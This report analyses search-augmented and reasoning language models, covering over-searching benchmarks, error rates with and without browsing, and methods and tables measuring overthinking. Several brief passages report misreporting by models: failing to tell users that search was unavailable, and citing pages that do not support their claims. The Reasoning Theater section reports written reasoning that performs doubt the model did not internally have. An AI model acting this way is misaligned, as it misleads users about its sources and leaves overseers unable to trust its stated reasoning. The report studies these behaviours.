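*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about something unknown that a search can't settle, such as who will win an election in 2075. Others contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). The other half are answerable questions, chosen to be similar in length and subject to each type of unanswerable question.

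Researchers ran nine models with and without search over a copy of Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of responses that correctly withheld an answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. For most of these models, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

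Models also withheld an answer more often when the search results contained what Xie and colleagues call negative evidence, such as a statement that nobody knows the answer. Negative evidence is rare for most false assumptions because few people write down facts such as that tigers don't lay eggs.

To include cost, Xie and colleagues calculate tokens per correct response. The cost of each response is

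generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches

and the measure is the total cost divided by the number of correct responses, including correct refusals to answer. Suppose each response generates 400 tokens, takes in 2,000 and uses two searches. It costs 400 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,900, and if half the responses are correct, the result is 3,800 per correct response.

As the limit on searches rose from 0 to 19, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on answerable questions levelled off at a limit of around seven, while its cost kept rising. Raising its effort setting from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, but left overall accuracy at about 60%. For a deep research version of the same model, the cost per correct response was about 38,900, or 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

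### Memory and search in the FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite scores memory and search separately, along with two other skills. Cheng and colleagues describe its four parts:

- Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions based on what users commonly ask, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Each answer is in Wikipedia, and five open-weight models all got each question wrong.
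- Search has 1,884 questions that mostly require several steps. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences between companies' search engines don't affect the scores.
- Grounding asks for long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as finance, law and medicine.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, such as which genus a butterfly belongs to. A response must include the essential facts on a human-written list and must not contradict any fact on it.

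The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracies. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. The table lists eight of the 15 models from the December 2025 launch.

| Model (December 2025) | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8 |
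| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 50.0% | 41.8% | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% | 45.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% | 43.1% | 17.7% | 36.0 |

The models differ much less in accuracy when they can search. Across all 15, accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% on Parametric but only from 60% to 84% on Search. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 46 percentage points from memory and by 11 with search. GPT-5 mini had very low accuracy from memory, but it did better with search than GPT-5.1, a larger model with far higher accuracy from memory.

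Measuring the gain from search would require running the Search questions with the tool switched off, because a model's two scores come from different questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 63% on one set and 64% on the other, but search could still have helped it. Cheng and colleagues removed every Search question that the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, so a model working from memory would presumably score badly on the rest.

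Models can also answer many search benchmark questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without tools on four search benchmarks. Across 24 model-benchmark pairs, the models still answered an average of 38.9% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead on FACTS Search may therefore come from memory rather than search.

Accuracy on Search, as in closed-book tests, does not show how willing models are to decline questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 17% of the questions and got about 10% wrong. Gemini 3 Pro declined 4% and got about 12% wrong, while GPT-5 declined 9% and got about 13% wrong. Net scores are about 63 for Opus, 72 for Gemini and 65 for GPT-5, so Gemini still leads Opus, but by slightly less than on accuracy.

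More searching didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5 and 4.7 for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5.1 searched about as often as Gemini 3 Pro but scored 21 points lower, so how well a model writes queries or reads the results must matter more than how many searches it makes.

Kaggle has since revised its board. On March 25, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall score (67.7) and led on Search (85.6%) and Parametric (78.9%), while GPT-5.2 led on Grounding (76.2%), according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had a higher overall score, 68.8, in December, so Kaggle must have either changed that score or left the model off the later board. Scores from the launch table therefore shouldn't be compared with scores from the later board. The March scores also predate GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable.

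### The laboratories' figures with browsing on and off

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is unusually helpful because it gives error rates on the same tests with and without browsing. The tests require long answers, and a grader checks each claim. FActScore uses biographies, and LongFact uses questions about concepts and objects.

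| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped most on the biographies, where the model had made the most errors from memory. The differences between models also shrank. In OpenAI's charts, FActScore error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% with browsing off and from 1.0% to 5.7% with browsing on, though the browsing-on chart covers fewer models.

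Error rates were higher on real requests. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5 Thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so GPT-5 Thinking didn't achieve its lower error rate simply by writing much less.

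More recent system cards don't provide the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, but the card doesn't separate the results by whether the model browsed. OpenAI warns that these conversations are much harder than normal use, so the absolute error rates don't apply to everyday questions.

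Anthropic ran the factual tests for Claude Mythos Preview without search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. These results can't be compared with OpenAI's browsing results because the questions, the unit of scoring and the access to search all differ.

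### How search can add errors

Models often repeat mistakes from web pages, even on questions they would have answered correctly without searching. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested this with 90 questions, each asked once without tools and once with stored search results. The table covers the cases where those results contained a particular wrong answer.

| Model | Received the wrong answer | Adopted it, when received | Gave up a correct answer for it |
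|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 52% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 49% | 35% |

The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly without tools. All four models gave up a correct answer at least a third of the time. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models; Sonnet 5's range is 14% to 55%.

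How often a model receives a bad source matters as much as how readily it adopts that source's answer. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of adopting the wrong answer when it received it, but it received it least often, so it adopted the wrong answer on about 36% of all questions. Grok 4.6 received it every time and adopted it on 49%. A needless search can therefore waste time and money and also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

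A failed search can also make an answer worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes questions about obscure history on which every search failed and the model returned an empty answer, although it might have answered correctly from memory. In another case, a search returned the wrong value for an identifier, and the system used it in an otherwise correct calculation, so the final number was wrong.

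Outdated pages cause a different kind of error, because they may have been correct when written. Pathirage and Srijomkwan include a question about when a stock reached its highest price in the past year. The answer in their key was correct only on the day the article appeared, so a model that finds the article later and repeats it will be wrong. A test that uses this key will also mark an up-to-date answer as an error. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues had three people check each FACTS Search question and kept only those whose answers they didn't expect to change within five years.

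On HalluHard, even models with search often cited pages that didn't support their claims, and links can make an unsupported answer look well researched. A reader can check a citation by opening the link and looking for the specific claim, since a page on the right subject may not contain it.

Models that cannot search the web do not always tell the user. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A user who asked for current information and got no warning could reasonably assume that the model had looked it up.

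## How can you tell that a model has reasoned too long?

Length alone doesn't prove overthinking, so researchers need to find where a model could have stopped reasoning. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and make it answer from what it has so far. They count the reasoning up to the first cut that gives the correct answer as necessary and the rest as surplus.

In a test of six open-weight models in October 2026, well over half of the reasoning was unnecessary by a similar measure. Most of it only added time, but the models sometimes reached the correct answer and then didn't give it as their final answer.

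### Cutting the reasoning short

A trace is the text of a model's reasoning on one question. The table shows an invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" The answer is 47, which is the 33 multiples of 3 plus the 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 multiples of 15 that this sum counts twice.

| Cut after | Tokens so far | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
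| No reasoning | 0 | 53 |
| Counting the multiples of 3 and of 5 | 60 | 53 |
| Subtracting the 6 multiples of 15 | 110 | 47 |
| Listing the multiples of 15 as a check | 190 | 47 |
| Counting the numbers divisible by neither, as a second check | 330 | 47 |
| Stating the conclusion | 400 | 47 |

The model first reaches the correct answer after 110 tokens, so the other 290, or 72.5% of the trace, are surplus. They add delay and expense without changing the answer.

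The second check could have gone wrong, because 53 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, and a model might mistake that count for the answer. Changing its answer from 47 to 53 would be harmful overthinking. Someone who saw only the final answer couldn't tell whether the model had ever found 47.

To force an answer, the tester gives the model its own reasoning up to the point where it was cut, followed by a phrase that ends the reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) used "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, which the model filled in.

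### How often models lose a correct answer

In June 2026, Caldarella and colleagues published tests of five models that reason about images (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six sets of questions. Three sets were mathematics problems with figures, one was about science diagrams, and two were more general. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break.

On average, the models finished with the correct answer on 66.5% of the questions. On another 10.1%, they gave the correct answer when their reasoning was cut off at some earlier point, but finished with a wrong one. This share ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on the science diagrams to more than 20% for R1-VL on MathVision, one of the mathematics sets. If the models had always stopped when they first had the correct answer, their accuracy would have risen by about ten percentage points, more than it had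 risen from training them to reason.

Two other models did worse on text-only questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22.1% of the questions and InternS1 on 20.3%. Both lost one on 33.3% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, but that figure is rough because there are only 30 problems.

Harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to write its own answer than when it chose from a list. Among image questions that a model had solved at some point, it lost the correct answer on 24% of the free-form ones and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that a list of options helps by giving the model fewer other answers to drift to. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because the free-form questions come mainly from the mathematics sets, where the models lost more answers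 anyway.

Caldarella and colleagues tried to curb overthinking with a rule that ended the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. The rule cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The size of that rise is doubtful. Accuracy and the harmful rate should add up to the share of questions solved at some point, which can't increase because a shortened trace contains nothing that the full one lacks. Yet they add up to 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the shortened ones. The fall in accuracy is easier to explain, because the rule can stop a model on a wrong answer that it would have corrected later.

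Training a model to reason less worked somewhat better. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between quick and slow answers, was almost as accurate as VL-Rethinker with traces half as long. Its harmful rate was 8.6%, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker.

To find the cause, the researchers had another language model compare the last correct cut with the final answer in 4,842 harmful traces. Usually the original model had misread the picture or drawn a conclusion that didn't follow. Arithmetic was not the most common cause for any model on any set. In one trace, the model correctly counted six bricks, then wrongly described two as missing and changed its answer to five. In another, asked which animal would become scarcer if gulls disappeared, the model correctly chose krill but then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

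### Measuring surplus and loss separately

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), Guan, Li and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning about every 256 tokens. Because a single forced answer can be right by luck, they collected 16 answers at each cut and recorded the share that were correct.

Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens up to cut k, P(k) the share of correct answers there, and n the end of the trace. The reference point k* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value. The two measures are

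Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

The Overthinking Ratio is the share of the reasoning that comes after the point where the model is most accurate, and the Accuracy Degradation is how much accuracy it loses between that point and the end. Suppose that the six cuts in the invented trace gave 2, 3, 14, 16, 12 and 12 correct answers out of 16. The best point is the fourth cut, at 190 of the 400 tokens, where all 16 answers were correct. The Overthinking Ratio is 1 − 190/400, or 52.5%, and the Accuracy Degradation is 100% − 75%, or 25 percentage points. The ratio is lower than the 72.5% found earlier because this method counts from the point where the model is most accurate instead of from its first correct answer.

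Guan and colleagues applied this to 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, with 16 traces per question from each of six open-weight models. The three "distilled" models in the table are smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.1% | 7.68 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.5% | 9.07 |
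| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.4% | 5.64 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 66.7% | 13.40 |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 64.8% | 9.50 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 68.6% | 8.88 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Qwen3-30B had the most surplus and the smallest loss, so a model that reasons far past its best point isn't necessarily one that talks itself out of correct answers. (Comparing models by how many tokens they use is a different exercise.)

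You can learn little about a model from a single trace. When the same model answered the same question twice, its Overthinking Ratio differed by 20 points on average and its Accuracy Degradation by 10.

### Why mathematics and science questions differ

The loss depended more on the kind of question than on the model. The next table shows averages across the six models. "Without reasoning" is the accuracy at the first cut, before any reasoning, and "at the end" is the accuracy of the models' normal answers.

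| Questions | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation (points) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.83 | 69% | 95% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.88 | 13% | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 | 26% | 62% |
| GPQA (science) | 61.4% | 16.98 | 37% | 63% |

MATH500 has the most surplus because it is easy for these models. They could answer more than two-thirds of the questions with no reasoning, so accuracy on many traces peaks at or near the start, and nearly all the reasoning after that counts as surplus. Final accuracy is 95%, so the average loss in accuracy can't be much more than 5 points.

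On GPQA the models finished at 63%, which leaves far more room for correct answers to have been lost. The type of knowledge probably matters too. A model can check a sum by redoing it, and a correct sum will usually come out the same. Reasoning is less useful for checking a half-remembered chemistry fact, and each new argument for another option may change the answer.

Part of the GPQA loss is probably an artefact of the measure. The reference point is the best of many noisy scores, so it is usually too high. GPQA traces average about 5,700 tokens, which makes roughly 22 cuts, each scored out of 16. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at every cut, its best score would exceed 70% by chance alone. The measure would then show a loss of over 20 points, although the model's chance of being right had not changed. This can hardly happen on MATH500, where the models are nearly always right.

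Guan and colleagues' own check also suggests that the true loss is probably smaller than the published one. With only 4 answers per cut, the average loss would have been 11.07 points, compared with 9.87 for 8 answers and 9.03 for 16, and it was still falling at 16.

The two subjects differ much less in surplus than in loss. GPQA's Overthinking Ratio is 61.4%, which is lower than MATH500's but higher than AIME's. Some of this surplus comes from questions the model never gets right. If every forced answer is wrong, accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest "best" point is the start and the whole trace counts as surplus. Stopping at once would have saved tokens, but this could only be determined afterwards.

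Guan and colleagues also calculated how well the models could do if each trace were stopped at the best point, chosen with hindsight. The models could match their normal accuracy of 72% with 14% of the tokens, or with 35% if all traces for one question had to share a token limit. With more tokens than the 14%, stopping each trace at its best point could raise accuracy to about 81%, though that figure is inflated by picking the best of many noisy scores. The three existing methods they tested, each representing a different stopping strategy, all fell short of what hindsight could achieve.

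### What models do in the surplus

Models spend much of their extra reasoning rechecking an answer or trying alternatives to it. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, October 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into "sub-thoughts", each of which arrives at an answer, and to label how each one related to those before it, for example as a check, a correction, a return to an earlier path or a digression. The paper mapped each trace with a point for every different answer and lines for the moves between them.

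Traces with at least three different answers showed two main patterns. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the four models mapped, was an "Explorer". It moved between answers and could reach the correct one at any stage, so it sometimes found the correct answer early and dropped it. The other three models, including Qwen3-32B, showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were mostly wrong, and they reached the correct one near the end, then checked it repeatedly.

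In a test of date arithmetic over hundreds or thousands of days, Qwen3-235B, the Explorer, got 63% right when the researchers stopped it after eight sub-thoughts, but only 53% when it ran to its natural end. Qwen3-32B, the Late Lander, got 85% and 84%, so its extra reasoning mostly wasted time.

Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as reasoning that continues after the gain from one more sub-thought drops below a threshold. This definition accounts for small improvements that a rule based on the first correct answer ignores. But researchers have to choose the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues chose a different one for each of these two models.

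Rechecking rarely changes a model's answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark every line where the trace proposed an answer. More than 90% of the reasoning between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

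With this method, reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, less than the average surplus that Guan and colleagues found. The models and questions differ, but one would expect a gap anyway, because a model that is forced to answer can be correct before it has written down any answer on its own.

Unproductive reflection, like length, can be a sign that reasoning has gone wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) searched traces for simple word patterns, such as those that appear when a model keeps rephrasing a point without making progress. Among traces of similar length from a small Nemotron model, the wrong ones contained more of this unproductive reflection than the right ones.

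### What the first correct point can't show

The method needs the answer key, which a model doesn't have while working. In the invented trace, the model could not have determined at 110 tokens that 47 was correct and that 53 had been wrong. The first correct point therefore measures how much reasoning was unnecessary in hindsight, not whether it was sensible to continue. Some researchers avoid the key by looking for the first appearance of the model's own final answer, as in *The First Impression Problem* (2025). This can find repetition but not harmful overthinking, because it uses the final answer as the target even when that answer is wrong.

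An early correct answer can also be luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random at five separate cuts has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75^5) of being right at least once. If it then settles on a wrong option, the method counts this as harmful overthinking, even though the model was only guessing. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should make harmful overthinking more common on multiple-choice questions, and they found it was less common. This is a good argument against luck as the main explanation overall, but it leaves open how much of the 11% on multiple-choice questions is luck. Luck can also affect free-form questions, when a trace is cut while the model is considering the correct answer as one of several.

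Rechecking that is useless on one question may help on another. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. A stopping rule that helps one model can also hurt another. When Zhang and colleagues stopped models after two checks in a row, Qwen3-235B did better than when it ran to the end, but Qwen3-32B dropped from 84% to 69%. Allowing a third check brought Qwen3-32B back to 80%.

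The forced answer may not be what the model would have given if it had stopped by itself. Caldarella and colleagues repeated one of their tests with different random seeds, closing phrases and programs for reading the answers. Their estimates of how much reasoning each question needed stayed similar, though changing the closing phrase affected them most. Some cuts give no usable answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some", excluded 1,163 traces from Qwen3.5-9B because they gave an invalid answer at one or more cuts. Guan and colleagues count such answers as wrong, which can make a model look less ready to answer than it was.

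The text of the reasoning can be misleading too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would answer: making the model answer before it had finished reasoning, training a small program to predict the final answer from the model's internal state, and having another language model read the reasoning. On MMLU, a test that mostly asks for recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the beginning, well before the third could. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it was more than 90% confident from the first step, according to the program that read its internal state. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

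On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, so the reasoning seems to have helped the model reach its answer. Written doubts also sometimes reflected real uncertainty. Changes of direction were about twice as frequent in R1's MMLU traces when the internal measure didn't show confidence throughout as when it did. A trace full of "wait" and "let me check" may therefore come from a model that is still undecided or from one that settled on an answer much earlier, and forced answers help distinguish the two.

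### Why most results come from open-weight models

To use this method, a tester has to read the full trace, cut it and have the model continue from the cut. The makers of the leading closed models don't allow this. OpenAI's API hides the reasoning text. Developers can send the reasoning back to continue a conversation, but only in a form they can't read.

According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude's interface shows either a summary of the model's reasoning or nothing. A different model writes the summary, so its length is a poor guide to the length of the reasoning. The interface returns the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which developers must send back unchanged. Asking several recent Claude models to write out their internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal.

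Lowering the limit on output tokens isn't a substitute, because the response may end without an answer. Rerunning the question at a lower effort setting isn't one either, because the model writes a new trace, and two traces for the same question can differ a lot.

Researchers can see the raw reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight models, which is why Guan and colleagues' table includes GPT-OSS-20B but not GPT-6. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the open-weight models can pass this reasoning on, and says it may be useful for research. A low Overthinking Ratio for GPT-OSS-20B isn't evidence about GPT-6, which is much newer and was trained differently.

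Developers could run the test on their own closed models, since they have the full reasoning traces. Outsiders see only the final answer and the number of tokens, so they can tell how much a closed model reasoned but not where in its reasoning it first reached the answer.

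## Which models spend more reasoning than a question needs?

In measurements published up to September 2026, open-weight models usually used the most tokens for a given accuracy, and OpenAI's models the fewest. But the effort setting can matter as much as which company made the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 uses 11 times as many tokens at max effort as at low.

To compare closed models, testers give them the same questions and count the tokens that each company bills for. If two models get about the same share right and one uses five times as many tokens, most of the longer one's reasoning wasn't necessary for that accuracy. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as overthinking a task if a more concise model does at least as well. The wordier model might still lose accuracy if it stopped sooner.

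### What a token count includes

Companies' tokenizers divide text differently, so the same paragraph can have different token counts. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) ran the tokenizers of several mainstream models over one model's complete output and got totals within 10% of each other. That difference is far too small to explain a twofold gap in token counts, although the test covered only one model's text.

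Visible summaries of a model's reasoning cannot replace billed token counts for measuring how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis uses the token counts that each provider reports, or a standard tokenizer in the rare cases where a provider reports none. Billed output also includes the answer and any code or tool requests, so a long program raises the count even when the model doesn't overthink.

Price per token is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 60% more per task at max effort, because it uses fewer tokens. Du and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but cost half as much.

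Counts from different versions of a test also can't be compared directly. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 at max effort an Intelligence Index score of 66, at a cost of $3.76 per task. Eight days later, it gave the same model at the same effort a score of 53 on a newer version of the Index, at a cost of $7.63 per task.

### Easy questions and hard ones in OptimalThinkingBench

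*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models for overthinking on easy questions and for underthinking on hard ones, where a model gets a question wrong because it reasons too little.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general easy questions, which cover 72 fields from law to forestry. One example is how many centimeters long a 1-meter steel rod is. The same model then answered each question eight times, and the team kept a question only if all eight answers matched the original answer. That left 1,327 questions, and the team added 133 easy problems from an existing mathematics test.

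For the hard set, the team started with 100 kinds of puzzle. They kept only those on which Qwen3-1.7B, using reasoning, scored more than 10 percentage points higher than Qwen3-235B, which is more than 100 times larger but did not use reasoning. Eleven kinds passed, including mazes and problems from the game of Go. The hard set contains 50 puzzles of each kind and 60 competition mathematics problems, for a total of 610 items. Models without reasoning were almost bound to do badly on it because of how the puzzles were selected.

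On the easy set, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns

1 − reasoning tokens / 1,000

but never less than zero. A correct answer after 250 reasoning tokens therefore earns 0.75, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. (Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as the area under a curve, which comes to the same thing.) The hard set counts accuracy alone, with no limit on tokens. If E is the average on the easy set and H the accuracy on the hard set, the combined score is

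2 × E × H / (E + H)

This is always closer to the lower of the two, so a model has to do well on both.

| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: reasoning tokens | Easy: score | Hard: accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
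| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 0 | 97.1 | 21.7% | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Magistral Small | 95.7% | 3,303 | 6.4 | 42.9% | 11.2 |

All the reasoning models except three small ones were at least 93% accurate on the easy set, but their token use differed more than twentyfold. Mistral's Magistral Small used over 3,300 tokens on questions like the one about the steel rod.

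Some of the long traces ended in a wrong answer. Asked which pop star is known for "Thank U, Next", one model named Ariana Grande partway through its reasoning but answered Lady Gaga. In a case of underthinking, by contrast, one model without reasoning wrote that it would use a systematic search method, then declared its first attempt correct without searching further.

The 1,000-token limit strongly affects the ranking. Qwen3-235B answers nearly three times as many hard items correctly with reasoning on as with it off, but its combined score is lower. With a 5,000-token limit, its easy score would rise to about 66 and its combined score to about 60, nearly double its combined score with reasoning off. The token counts and accuracies are therefore more useful than the combined score to readers who would choose a different limit.

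### Basic arithmetic

Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models on even simpler problems. The 14 tasks include adding a list of numbers, finding a median and counting the odd numbers. A program generates fresh problems for each test, so models can't have memorized them. The study first appeared in July 2025 and now includes GPT-5.

Their Overthinking Score combines accuracy with token efficiency. If T is a model's average number of output tokens, and T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages in the study, then

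efficiency = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

Overthinking Score = 2 × accuracy × efficiency / (accuracy + efficiency)

Despite the name, a higher score is better. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency gets only 0.18.

| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens | Overthinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.2% | 329 | 0.930 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 3,608 | 0.727 |
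| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 2,846 | 0.668 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | 0.352 |

The most informative comparison is between Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens, and its accuracy was 6.7 percentage points lower. On one division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456, because it checked the result three times. Instructions to be concise cut Phi-4-reasoning's tokens by 63% but also lowered its accuracy.

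Small differences in the Overthinking Score deserve little weight. Efficiency depends on which other models are in the study, so adding one extremely wordy model would raise every other model's score. Also, Qwen3-32B used fewer tokens on average than Qwen3-14B and was almost as accurate, but scored clearly lower. Averaging over 14 separate tasks may explain this.

Raising the effort setting improved accuracy by almost nothing. GPT-5 got 97% right at both medium and high, and o3 got 97% at low, medium and high while using about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. More reasoning could hardly have helped, because there were so few errors left to correct. This is a good reason to use low effort for arithmetic, but the result doesn't apply to harder work.

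### Equal accuracy on harder problems: OckBench

OckBench has 200 problems: 100 in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. Du and colleagues first removed problems that nearly every model or almost no model solved. From the rest, they chose those on which token use varied most between models. They then tested 37 combinations of model and effort, and ranked them by

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(T / 10,000 + 1)

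where accuracy is a percentage and T is the average number of output tokens, including the answer. Going from 20,000 tokens to 40,000 costs a model about 5 points.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Average output tokens | Cost of all 200 | OckScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, none | 26.0% | 260 | $1.60 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 75.0% | 1,603 | $9.60 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | $28.20 | 82.2 |
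| GPT-5.5, high | 88.5% | 10,018 | $60.10 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | $79.60 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 | $37.40 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 3,263 | $7.80 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 | $142.90 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 | 60.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.0% | 42,243 | $29.60 | 58.5 |
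| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,178 | $12.30 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | $3.50 | −3.9 |

With 200 problems, accuracy has a margin of error of about five points, so GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are effectively tied, but their token use differs widely. Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so moving to a new version of a model can change token use as much as switching to another company's model.

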